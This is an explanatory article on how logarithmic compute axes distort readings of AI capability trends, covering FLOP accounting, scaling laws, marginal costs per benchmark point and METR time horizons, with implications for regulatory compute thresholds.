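# Reading log-scale AI capability trends when setting compute thresholds

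## What compute, benchmark scores and logarithmic axes measure

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law imposes duties on the model or its developer. Lawmakers who use such thresholds assume that more computation makes a model more capable. The evidence is usually a chart that plots models' test scores against their training computation, with scores rising from left to right. On most of these charts the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by ten. This can make diminishing returns look like steady progress, and anyone who sets a threshold from such a chart has to know how to correct for it.

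### Counting operations

Computation in AI is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. "Compute" is the number of FLOP used to train or run a model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, gives the usual conventions for counting FLOP in *Estimation*, which documents its public database of AI models. A combined multiply-and-add counts as two FLOP, even though chips often perform it in one step. An operation on low-precision numbers counts as much as one on high-precision numbers, although chips perform it faster.

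A FLOP count is a total number of operations, and compute thresholds refer to this total. Chip makers quote a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and people confuse the two because the abbreviations are nearly the same. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, gives speeds in "TFLOPS" and totals in "TFLOPs" within a few lines of each other (the T stands for a trillion). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that "compute" can also mean the calculating speed of a processor, or the processors themselves.

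Total compute is the peak speed of a chip multiplied by the number of chips, the seconds they run and their utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed they reach in practice. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs. Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, which took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At an assumed utilization of 30 percent, the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* starts from the total instead and calculates the chip time needed on the H100, then Nvidia's latest chip. At 40 percent utilization, 10^25 FLOP take about 3.5 million chip-hours and 10^26 take about 35 million. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need two weeks for 10^25 FLOP and just under five months for 10^26.

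There is a shorter way when the developer has disclosed the model's design. A language model consists of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and reads text in fragments called tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two FLOP per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more, hence the common rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

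Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By this rule, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text.

### Where a model's compute goes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the loss is its average prediction error. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes this order as the standard pipeline. Engineers call all training after pre-training "post-training". Answering users' questions then uses inference compute,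 at roughly two FLOP per parameter for each token. Training uses six, so a model has to process about three times as many tokens in use as it did in training before its inference compute overtakes its training compute.

Pre-training used to take nearly all of a model's training compute. *EngGPT2* reports 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP in total, of which pre-training took 5.5 × 10^22 (97 percent) and post-training 3.6 × 10^20 (about 0.6 percent). Post-training's share is larger in chip-hours (4,000, against about 235,000 for pre-training), because it involves generating text token by token, which leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) made an educated guess that fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training it.

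Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found ways to use far more reinforcement learning effectively in "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Post-training took about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by the estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated that the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning in small models rises from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to about 28 percent at 680 million. Llama 3.1-405B has about 600 times as many parameters as the largest of these, so the rise is at most weak evidence about frontier models (the most capable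 ones at a given time).

Omitting post-training compute from a chart barely changes a model's position. If the axis shows only pre-training compute and post-training adds another quarter, the point should move right by about a tenth of the distance between powers of ten. The larger problem is that a FLOP of post-training may add much more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, in which case two models at the same place on the axis can differ in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during use.

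Published figures for a model's training compute also leave out most of what its developer spent on research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put the final runs behind released models at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP. Serving users is a separate expense of similar size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a roughly even split of OpenAI's 2025 compute between R&D and inference.

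### The same five models on two charts

The vertical axis usually shows a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test tasks that a model gets right. The table below uses invented numbers to show how five models might score if they differed only in training compute. The last two columns give each model's distance from the left edge of a chart 100 millimetres wide.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Place on an ordinary axis | Place on a logarithmic axis |
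|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 20% | 0.01 mm | 0 mm |
| 10^23 | 35% | 0.1 mm | 25 mm |
| 10^24 | 50% | 1 mm | 50 mm |
| 10^25 | 65% | 10 mm | 75 mm |
| 10^26 | 80% | 100 mm | 100 mm |

On the linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts of compute, here 10^24 FLOP per millimetre. Four of the five models fall within the first centimetre, where the line rises from 20 to 65 percent. It rises only 15 points over the remaining nine centimetres, so the curve appears to show diminishing returns.

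On the logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, and 25 millimetres always mean a factor of ten. The same five models now lie on a straight line:

score = 20 + 15 × log10(compute ÷ 10^22)

The log10 of a number is the exponent to which 10 must be raised to give that number, so log10 of 1,000 is 3. Both drawings show the same data. The last 15 points took ten times as much additional compute as the 15 before them, but on the logarithmic axis both gains take up the same width. Values between the gridlines are also easy to misread. The point halfway between 10^25 and 10^26 is about 3.2 × 10^25, but a reader used to ordinary axes would guess 5.5 × 10^25.

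The name "log-x chart" comes from Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay prompted by the charts with which OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model. Readers are probably more familiar with charts that have the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis. The standard chart of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, shows the years from 1970 to 2020 along the bottom and 1,000 to 50 billion transistors up the side. A straight line on that chart means the number of transistors grows by the same factor each year. On an ordinary vertical axis, the same growth would look almost flat for decades and then rise steeply. The logarithmic scale compresses the gains, so the line understates the growth. A log-x chart compresses the compute instead, so a straight line makes the returns look better than they are.

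Forethought calls such returns "disappointing", but that judgement cannot rest on the shape of the graph alone. Whether a gain of 15 points is worth ten times the compute depends on what the higher-scoring model can do and on the price of compute. The logarithmic axis is a reasonable choice, since data that span four factors of ten are nearly illegible on an ordinary one. The trend is straight only in the middle of the range. A percentage cannot pass 100, so over a wide enough range of compute the points trace a flattened S. In the examples the essay discusses, the straight stretch runs from about 20 to about 80 percent.

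### How large real training runs are

Epoch AI's inventory of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and runs to about mid-2025. The table lists five of them, plus Grok 4, which Epoch AI names as the largest known training run in a separate, undated summary. The last column gives each model's position on a logarithmic x-axis, measured in tenfold steps from 10^25.

| Model (developer) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's label for the estimate | Tenfold steps above 10^25 |
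|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | low-precision | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | high-precision | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 | low-precision | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative | 1.18 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | high-precision | 1.66 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | none given | 1.70 |

Grok 4 took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, but the two are less than one and a half gridlines apart on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis.

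Several of these figures are uncertain. The GPT-4 estimate relies on secondhand reports about chips and training time. Epoch AI's documentation uses it as an example of a "speculative" estimate, which means a 90 percent interval extending a factor of 31 in either direction, while the inventory labels it "low-precision". For GPT-4.5, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes another tenfold increase in pre-training compute after GPT-4, which would mean about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the inventory's figure.

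When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers the compute of many models from their benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts scores, because they are derived from scores. A chart that includes them will make the relationship look closer than the evidence shows. Epoch advises leaving such models out of any analysis of that relationship.

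Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives the newest figure, which is fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 percent interval in Epoch AI's summary is fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the largest runs move one tenfold step to the right on the compute axis in about 17 months. If a score gains 15 points per tenfold step, as in the invented table, and compute grows by 0.7 of a step a year, a chart of scores against dates shows a straight line rising about 10 points a year, but not the fivefold yearly growth in compute behind it.

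The growth rate describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Epoch expected the older trend to return once developers had learned to scale up post-training. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, and Epoch warns that if runs stop getting longer, the whole trend could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips.

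There seems to be no documented estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, with entries from 4 November to 3 December 2026, includes a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 on real work tasks but gives no figure for either model's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, the largest run would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation. A chart that places a 2026 model at a definite point on the compute axis needs to cite a source for that figure.

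### What a threshold does in law

Regulators can use a compute threshold as a legal filter before anyone has tested a model, because developers can estimate training compute while planning the run. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". According to Erben and colleagues, its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On a log-x chart, such a threshold is a vertical line, but lawmakers care about the capability level at which the curve crosses it. With the invented scores above, moving the line from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove the presumption for models that score between 65 and 80 percent. If the curve rose by only 3 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same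 move would remove it for models barely distinguishable in capability from those already below the line, even though their developers would have used up to ten times as much compute.

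## How to turn a logarithmic compute axis into costs

The slope of a straight line on a log-x chart is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds. Anyone setting a budget or a threshold usually needs to know instead how much compute one more point requires, and how much money and time that compute takes.

### Reading the axes and the slope

On a logarithmic axis, equally spaced tick labels differ by a constant factor, as in 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 or 1, 2, 4, 8. Some charts label a compute axis with only the exponents (23, 24, 25), which makes it look linear even though each step still multiplies compute by ten. The meaning of a straight line depends on the scales of both axes, so both need checking. In the table, C is compute, S is the quantity on the vertical axis, and a, b and k are constants.

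| Compute axis | Vertical axis | Formula of a straight line | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | linear | S = a + bC | multiplies the gain above a by ten |
| logarithmic | linear | S = a + b log10(C) | adds b points |
| linear | logarithmic | S = a × 10^(kC) | raises S ÷ a to the tenth power |
| logarithmic | logarithmic | S = a × C^k | multiplies S by 10^k |

The slope b of a log-x chart is the number of points gained per order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of compute. You can calculate it by choosing two places far apart on the fitted line, rather than two individual models, and dividing the difference in score by the difference in log10(C). If the line passes through 42 percent at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and 62 percent at 3 × 10^25, it gains 20 points over two orders of magnitude, so b is 10. If the axis is marked in doublings, b is the gain per doubling divided by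 0.301, so three points per doubling is about ten points per order of magnitude.

### Compute, money and time per further point

Calculus gives the gain from one extra FLOP. Since log10(C) equals ln(C) ÷ ln(10), and the derivative of ln(C) is 1/C, the score S = a + b log10(C) has the marginal gain

dS/dC = b / (C ln 10)

where ln 10 is about 2.303. The marginal gain is inversely proportional to the compute already in use, so ten times the compute means a tenth of the gain per FLOP. Turning the fraction over gives the approximate price of the next point, 2.303 × C ÷ b. For a whole point the exact rule is that compute has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/b). At b = 10 that is 26 percent more compute for each point. At b = 3 it is 115 percent more, and at b = 30 only 8 percent.

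Take b = 10 and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Moving to 10^25 adds ten points and takes an additional 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The next ten points, from 10^25 to 10^26, take another 9 × 10^25, ten times as much. The compute needed per point also rises within each step. The first point above 10^24 takes 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the tenth takes 2.1 × 10^24, about eight times as much. In practice, a developer usually trains the larger model from scratch and so uses the full 10^25 FLOP, a little more than the difference between the two runs.

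According to Clark's figures, H100 chips at 40 percent utilization take about 3.5 million chip-hours per 10^25 FLOP. The first ten points therefore take roughly 3.2 million additional chip-hours, and the next ten take 32 million. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need 13 days for the first ten and a little over four months for the next ten. At an assumed price of two dollars per chip-hour, the first ten points cost about $6 million and the next ten about $63 million. Clark's figures imply a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and a run in a number format with half that speed would take twice the hours. These estimates leave out the experiments that precede a final run.

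The price of compute falls over time, so spending grows more slowly than FLOP. Forethought, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, says the price falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year. If a developer takes a year and a half to scale up its compute tenfold, the larger amount costs about six times as much.

The same slope also shows how many points a developer loses by using less compute. A developer who plans a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and halves it to avoid exceeding a threshold of 10^25 loses 10 × log10(2), or about three points.

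### Kaplan's scaling laws and the millionfold halving

Much of the industry's confidence in scaling goes back to a set of charts on which both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that the loss followed a power law in compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor:

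L = (C0 / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C0 is a constant and α is the exponent. Halving the loss means raising the compute by a factor of 2^(1/α). When a developer allocates compute optimally, the paper gives α as about 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The paper also reports 0.057, from runs that all processed the same amount of text per parameter update, but recommends 0.050 for predictions. With 0.057, halving the loss takes about 190,000 times the compute. A difference of 0.007 in the exponent changes the compute required more than fivefold, which is a good reason to distrust any cost estimate based on an exponent read off a chart by eye.

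*The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, centres on the millionfold figure. On Kaplan's compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises from 10^-7 to 10^-1 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). The improvement looks steep only because the plotting software cropped and stretched the axes to fit the line. The horizontal axis covers many orders of magnitude, while the vertical axis covers about half of one. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually count a problem as tractable if the compute it needs grows as some fixed power of what they ask for, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely above three.

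Those charts are now mainly of historical interest. The halving from 6 to 3 ended at less than 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, but they wrote that the trend had to level off because natural language is not fully predictable. They calculated that their laws would break down by about 10^4 petaflop/s-days (9 × 10^23 FLOP), at a loss near 1.7, but said this point could be off by a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is 24 times as high, which is above the upper end of that range. Extending the 2020 line to 10^25 FLOP gives a loss of about 1.5, lower than the level at which Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to stop.

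### Hoffmann's reply: some of the loss cannot be removed

Many sentences have more than one plausible next word, and no model can know which one the writer chose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave this unavoidable error its own term. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

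in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third is the penalty for limited training. The fit gave E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Getting from these two exponents to a price in compute takes one more step. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer has to divide any increase between a larger model and more text. Under the division that lowers the loss most, both penalties shrink at the same rate, as C^(-γ), where

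γ = αβ / (α + β)

With the fitted values γ is 0.154. Halving the removable part of the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

A later check lowered that figure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of the Hoffmann paper's plots. The published formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. First, it rounds β to 0.28 from the 0.2849 in the paper's source file, which inflates the third term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, a setting made the fitting program stop before it had found the best values, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. Stopping early also explained the paper's confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

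The corrected fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. That makes γ 0.178, so halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute. Each exponent has a standard error of 0.02. Raising both by that much lowers the multiple to about 40, and lowering both raises it to about 61. The replication has weaknesses too, because reading a loss from a colour is accurate only to about 0.01 and the main fit drops five outliers. But it resolves an inconsistency in the original. Hoffmann's team trained their model Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, as their other two methods recommended, while their formula implied about 70. The corrected formula gives about 20. The replication is therefore the better basis for a cost estimate, and 50 is a better round number for the compute multiple than 90.

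### Why a millionfold and fiftyfold can both be right

Kaplan's exponent gives the compute needed to halve the whole loss, while Hoffmann's gives the compute needed to halve only the part above the floor. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's rounded formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which 0.25 is above the floor. Ninety times the compute would reduce the total by 6 percent, to about 1.81. Kaplan's law would have predicted a 20 percent reduction for the same increase in compute. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve the whole loss from 1.94, because the result would be far below the floor.

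So the reply does not make compute any more productive. Forethought notes that Hoffmann's curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and takes this as evidence of even worse scaling. That is correct for the total loss, but Kaplan's paper contains a good argument that the total is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose someone appends a random string to every test passage. Every model's loss rises by an amount that training can't remove, so halving the total takes much more compute or becomes impossible, although the models are exactly as good as before. Distance from the floor doesn't have this problem, but the floor is estimated from the fit rather than observed directly, and moving it from 1.69 to 1.82 cuts Chinchilla's removable loss from about 0.25 to 0.16.

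In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) tested how much of the disagreement comes from method. They used the corrected Hoffmann formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then analysed the results Kaplan's way, fitting a power law without a floor and leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers for the model to work on). These can be half of all parameters in a small model but are a tiny share in a large one. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057. Based on the same simulated data, halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute, and halving the total loss takes about 23,000 times. The remaining gap between 23,000 and a million comes from small differences in the exponent. Pearce and Song recommend that future studies count all parameters and include a floor.

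Neither figure shows how much compute a useful capability takes, because loss does not measure usefulness, but the GPT series gives a rough idea. Forethought puts the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 at 4 × 10^21, 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each model took about 70 times as much as the one before. By either version of Hoffmann's formula, that increase roughly halves the removable loss if the developer divides the compute well between model size and training data. Users noticed a clear improvement each time, although better methods also contributed. Seventy times the compute is a lot for a visible improvement, so Ord's main complaint still holds after his number is corrected.

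### Why progress over time can still look steady

Developers have kept paying that price. If compute grows by a factor g every year, the score on a straight log-x trend rises by

points per year = b × log10(g)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues estimated for 2018 to 2024, log10(g) is 0.65, and a slope of ten points per order of magnitude gives 6.5 points a year. This rate stays constant as long as compute keeps growing by the same factor, even though each year's gain takes 4.5 times as much compute as the last. Over five years, the gain is 33 points and compute grows about 1,800-fold. With the price of compute falling by a factor of 1.4 each year, spending grows about 340-fold over the same period, more than tripling annually.

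| Yearly growth in training compute | Points per year at b = 10 | Years per order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 4.5-fold | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 1.4-fold (flat budget, cheaper chips) | 1.5 | 6.8 |

The last row matters most for forecasting. If budgets stopped growing, progress from training compute would fall by more than three quarters, even if the trend on the log-x chart held exactly. More efficient methods would add to the 1.5 points, but they are a separate source of progress. Forethought makes the same distinction, describing progress as impressive per year but not per dollar. Ord suggests one reason companies accept slow progress per dollar: the money a system earns may rise much faster than its test scores, especially if it can replace a large share of human labour.

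### What would end the growth

A company can keep multiplying its spending only while revenue or investment keeps up. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) discusses a post in which OpenAI showed its compute and revenue both tripling every year. OpenAI argued that compute produces better models, which bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. If that held indefinitely, money would not be the constraint. Ord doubted that the growth in compute causes the growth in revenue, because the two would have to rise in exact proportion even as training methods and the market changed. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. He also noted that the post does not make clear what its compute figure includes. The data cover only a couple of years, so the matching growth rates are weak evidence that compute drives revenue.

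Developers can shift some of their existing R&D compute spending to final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Raising that share to half would pay for a run five times larger on the same budget, but a fivefold increase equals about one year of growth at the recent pace, and a company can make this shift only once.

Chips and power have to grow too. A run lasting just under five months, as in Clark's example, would need a million H100s to reach 10^28 FLOP and ten million to reach 10^29. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 700 megawatts in the first case and 7 gigawatts in the second, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors. At 4.5-fold annual growth, the largest run would reach these sizes about two and three and a half years after Grok 4. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would delay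 these power demands but not eliminate them.

Longer runs account for about a third of past growth, but they offer little relief because runs cannot keep getting longer forever. If that third is measured on the logarithmic scale, losing it would reduce growth from 4.5-fold to 2.7-fold a year, and the gain from 6.5 points a year to 4.4.

Text may also run short. Each tenfold increase in compute requires roughly three times as many training tokens, according to Hoffmann's results. In one of the paper's projections, training requires 27 trillion tokens at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and 292 trillion at 1.75 × 10^28. Ord expects a shortage of high-quality text to shrink the share of compute that goes to pre-training.

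In February 2026 Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He saw room for about another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning before it matched the compute spent on pre-training, and for a further tenfold after that. He thought added compute would then become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020. He said this could happen even if the scaling laws for pre-training continue to hold, and that a new way of using compute might reverse the slowdown. This is one informed person's judgement. Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate shows no slowdown, but it is an average since 2020, so a recent change would barely affect it, and the lack of compute figures for the closed models of 2026 makes a change harder to detect. A forecast of steady progress should therefore state the growth in compute that it assumes.

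### Common misreadings

Readers can't calculate a usable slope from a chart whose compute axis has no numbers. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 had a logarithmic compute axis with no values on it, as Forethought pointed out. Suppose such a chart shows a gain of ten points per gridline. If the gridlines are doublings, b is 33 and a further point takes 7 percent more compute. If they are powers of ten, it takes 26 percent more. Even if readers know the spacing, they can't convert these percentages into FLOP until the developer says where the axis starts.

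A curve can look straight over a short range of compute. Suppose test scores follow an S-curve that passes 50 percent with a slope of ten points per order of magnitude of compute. Between 40 and 60 percent, a range of two orders of magnitude, the curve stays within 0.2 points of a straight line, and ordinary noise in the scores would hide the difference. Five orders of magnitude above the midpoint, the line reaches 100 percent but the curve reaches only 88. Gaining the next point on the curve then takes 77 percent more compute, rather than the 26 percent implied by the line's slope.

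Published scaling laws show something similar. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plots several of them together and finds that their slopes are similar between about 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP but diverge strongly outside that range. The paper says the range of the data might explain why studies report different exponents, but puts little weight on this explanation for its own fits, since adding a floor to the formula barely changed them.

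Extrapolation is the error most likely to affect a threshold, because 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP lie beyond most published experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Two of their methods for estimating the optimal training compute for a given model size agree to within about 20 percent at 400 million parameters. At 280 billion parameters, one gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 3.5 × 10^25, and at 10 trillion they differ almost fivefold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the scaling-law formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula fit the full set of original data well, but its predictions got worse as the compute gap between the smaller and larger runs widened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a scaling law as a local empirical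 model rather than a universal theorem.

Hoffmann's paper also fits separate lines, in its appendix, to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the compute range, and the slopes differ. The same simple check works on any chart with enough points. When the slopes differ, the line through the highest third is the better guide to the next order of magnitude, and the spread between the three slopes gives a first idea of how wrong the cost estimate could be.

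## How to check what the capability axis measures

The slope of a log-x chart shows how much more compute is needed to gain one point, but this is useful only to a reader who knows what a point is worth. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant worth. On a thermometer, one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. On a test, a rise from 40 to 50 percent may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 80 to 90, even if the better model still usually gets the higher score. Whether compute has diminishing returns therefore depends partly on the unit of the vertical axis, and the same test results can show diminishing returns in one unit but not in another.

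### Percentages and odds

The usual description of the flattened S that a percentage score traces on a log-x chart is a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (C50 / C)^m)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, C is compute, C50 is the compute at which the score reaches 50 percent, and m sets the steepness. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1. Rearranging the formula gives

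p / (1 − p) = (C / C50)^m

This is a power law. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 10^m, whether the model starts at 5 percent or at 95.

Raising a score from 50 to 90 percent adds 40 points and multiplies the odds of success by 9, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent adds only 9 points but multiplies the odds by 11. If the odds grow with the square root of compute (m = 0.5), the first improvement takes 81 times the compute and the second takes a further 121 times. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by about 3.2 in both ranges, but the average gain in points falls from 21 to about 4.

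The better unit depends on the use. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fractions of a percent determine whether anyone can rely on it, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which could be transformative even with a low success rate. Odds also become unreliable near the top of a test. Going from 98 to 99 percent roughly doubles the odds, but on a 200-question test that is a difference of only two answers, which two errors in the answer key could produce.

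### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each. If that chance is 0.90, the model completes the task 35 percent of the time (0.90^10). If it rises nine points to 0.99, the model completes the task 90 percent of the time, a gain of 55 points.

The next table uses invented numbers for six models whose error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The last column gives the task length, in steps, at which each model would succeed half the time.

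| Training compute (FLOP) | Success per step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 50% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10^22 | 75% | 6% | 2.4 |
| 10^23 | 88% | 26% | 5.2 |
| 10^24 | 94% | 52% | 11 |
| 10^25 | 97% | 73% | 22 |
| 10^26 | 98% | 85% | 44 |

All three columns describe the same models, but their curves have different shapes on a log-x chart. Success per step flattens from the start. Success on the ten-step task begins near zero, climbs steeply and then flattens, while the number of steps bends upward. Even in the last column, returns per FLOP diminish, because ten times the compute only doubles the number of steps. They would stop diminishing if ten times the compute increased the number of steps at least tenfold.

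Real agents (models that work through a task with software tools) fit this picture only roughly. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models them as having a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. In a discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord says a later analysis by Gus Hamilton convinced him that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

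### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses task length as its measure of capability. Its time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

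odds of success = (h / t)^α

In this formula, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and α is the steepness. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50 percent.

According to Ord's half-life paper, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about a quarter as long as their 50 percent horizon, which makes α about 1. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed 80 percent of the time on half-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of a little over a minute. The 99 percent figure is very uncertain because it depends on the shape of the curve far from most of the data. Estimates of the 99 percent horizon from Hamilton's model and METR's differ by a factor of 20.

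A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the model works alone. The model usually finishes its successful tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but not on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the models to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, rather than to an experienced employee.

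### Horizons grow about as fast as compute

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months in METR's updated chart, or eightfold growth a year. If the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute caused all of this growth, the horizon would rise as compute to the power 0.8 at the slower rate and 1.4 at the faster one. Ten times the compute would then make the horizon 6 or 24 times as long. Logarithmic returns would add a fixed number of minutes for each tenfold increase in compute, so returns do not look logarithmic on this measure.

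Training compute did not cause all of the growth in task length, however. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 very likely took at most about three times GPT-4's training compute, which does not explain so large an increase well. More efficient methods and more compute during use must account for much of the rest, so the powers of 0.8 and 1.4 overstate the effect of training compute alone.

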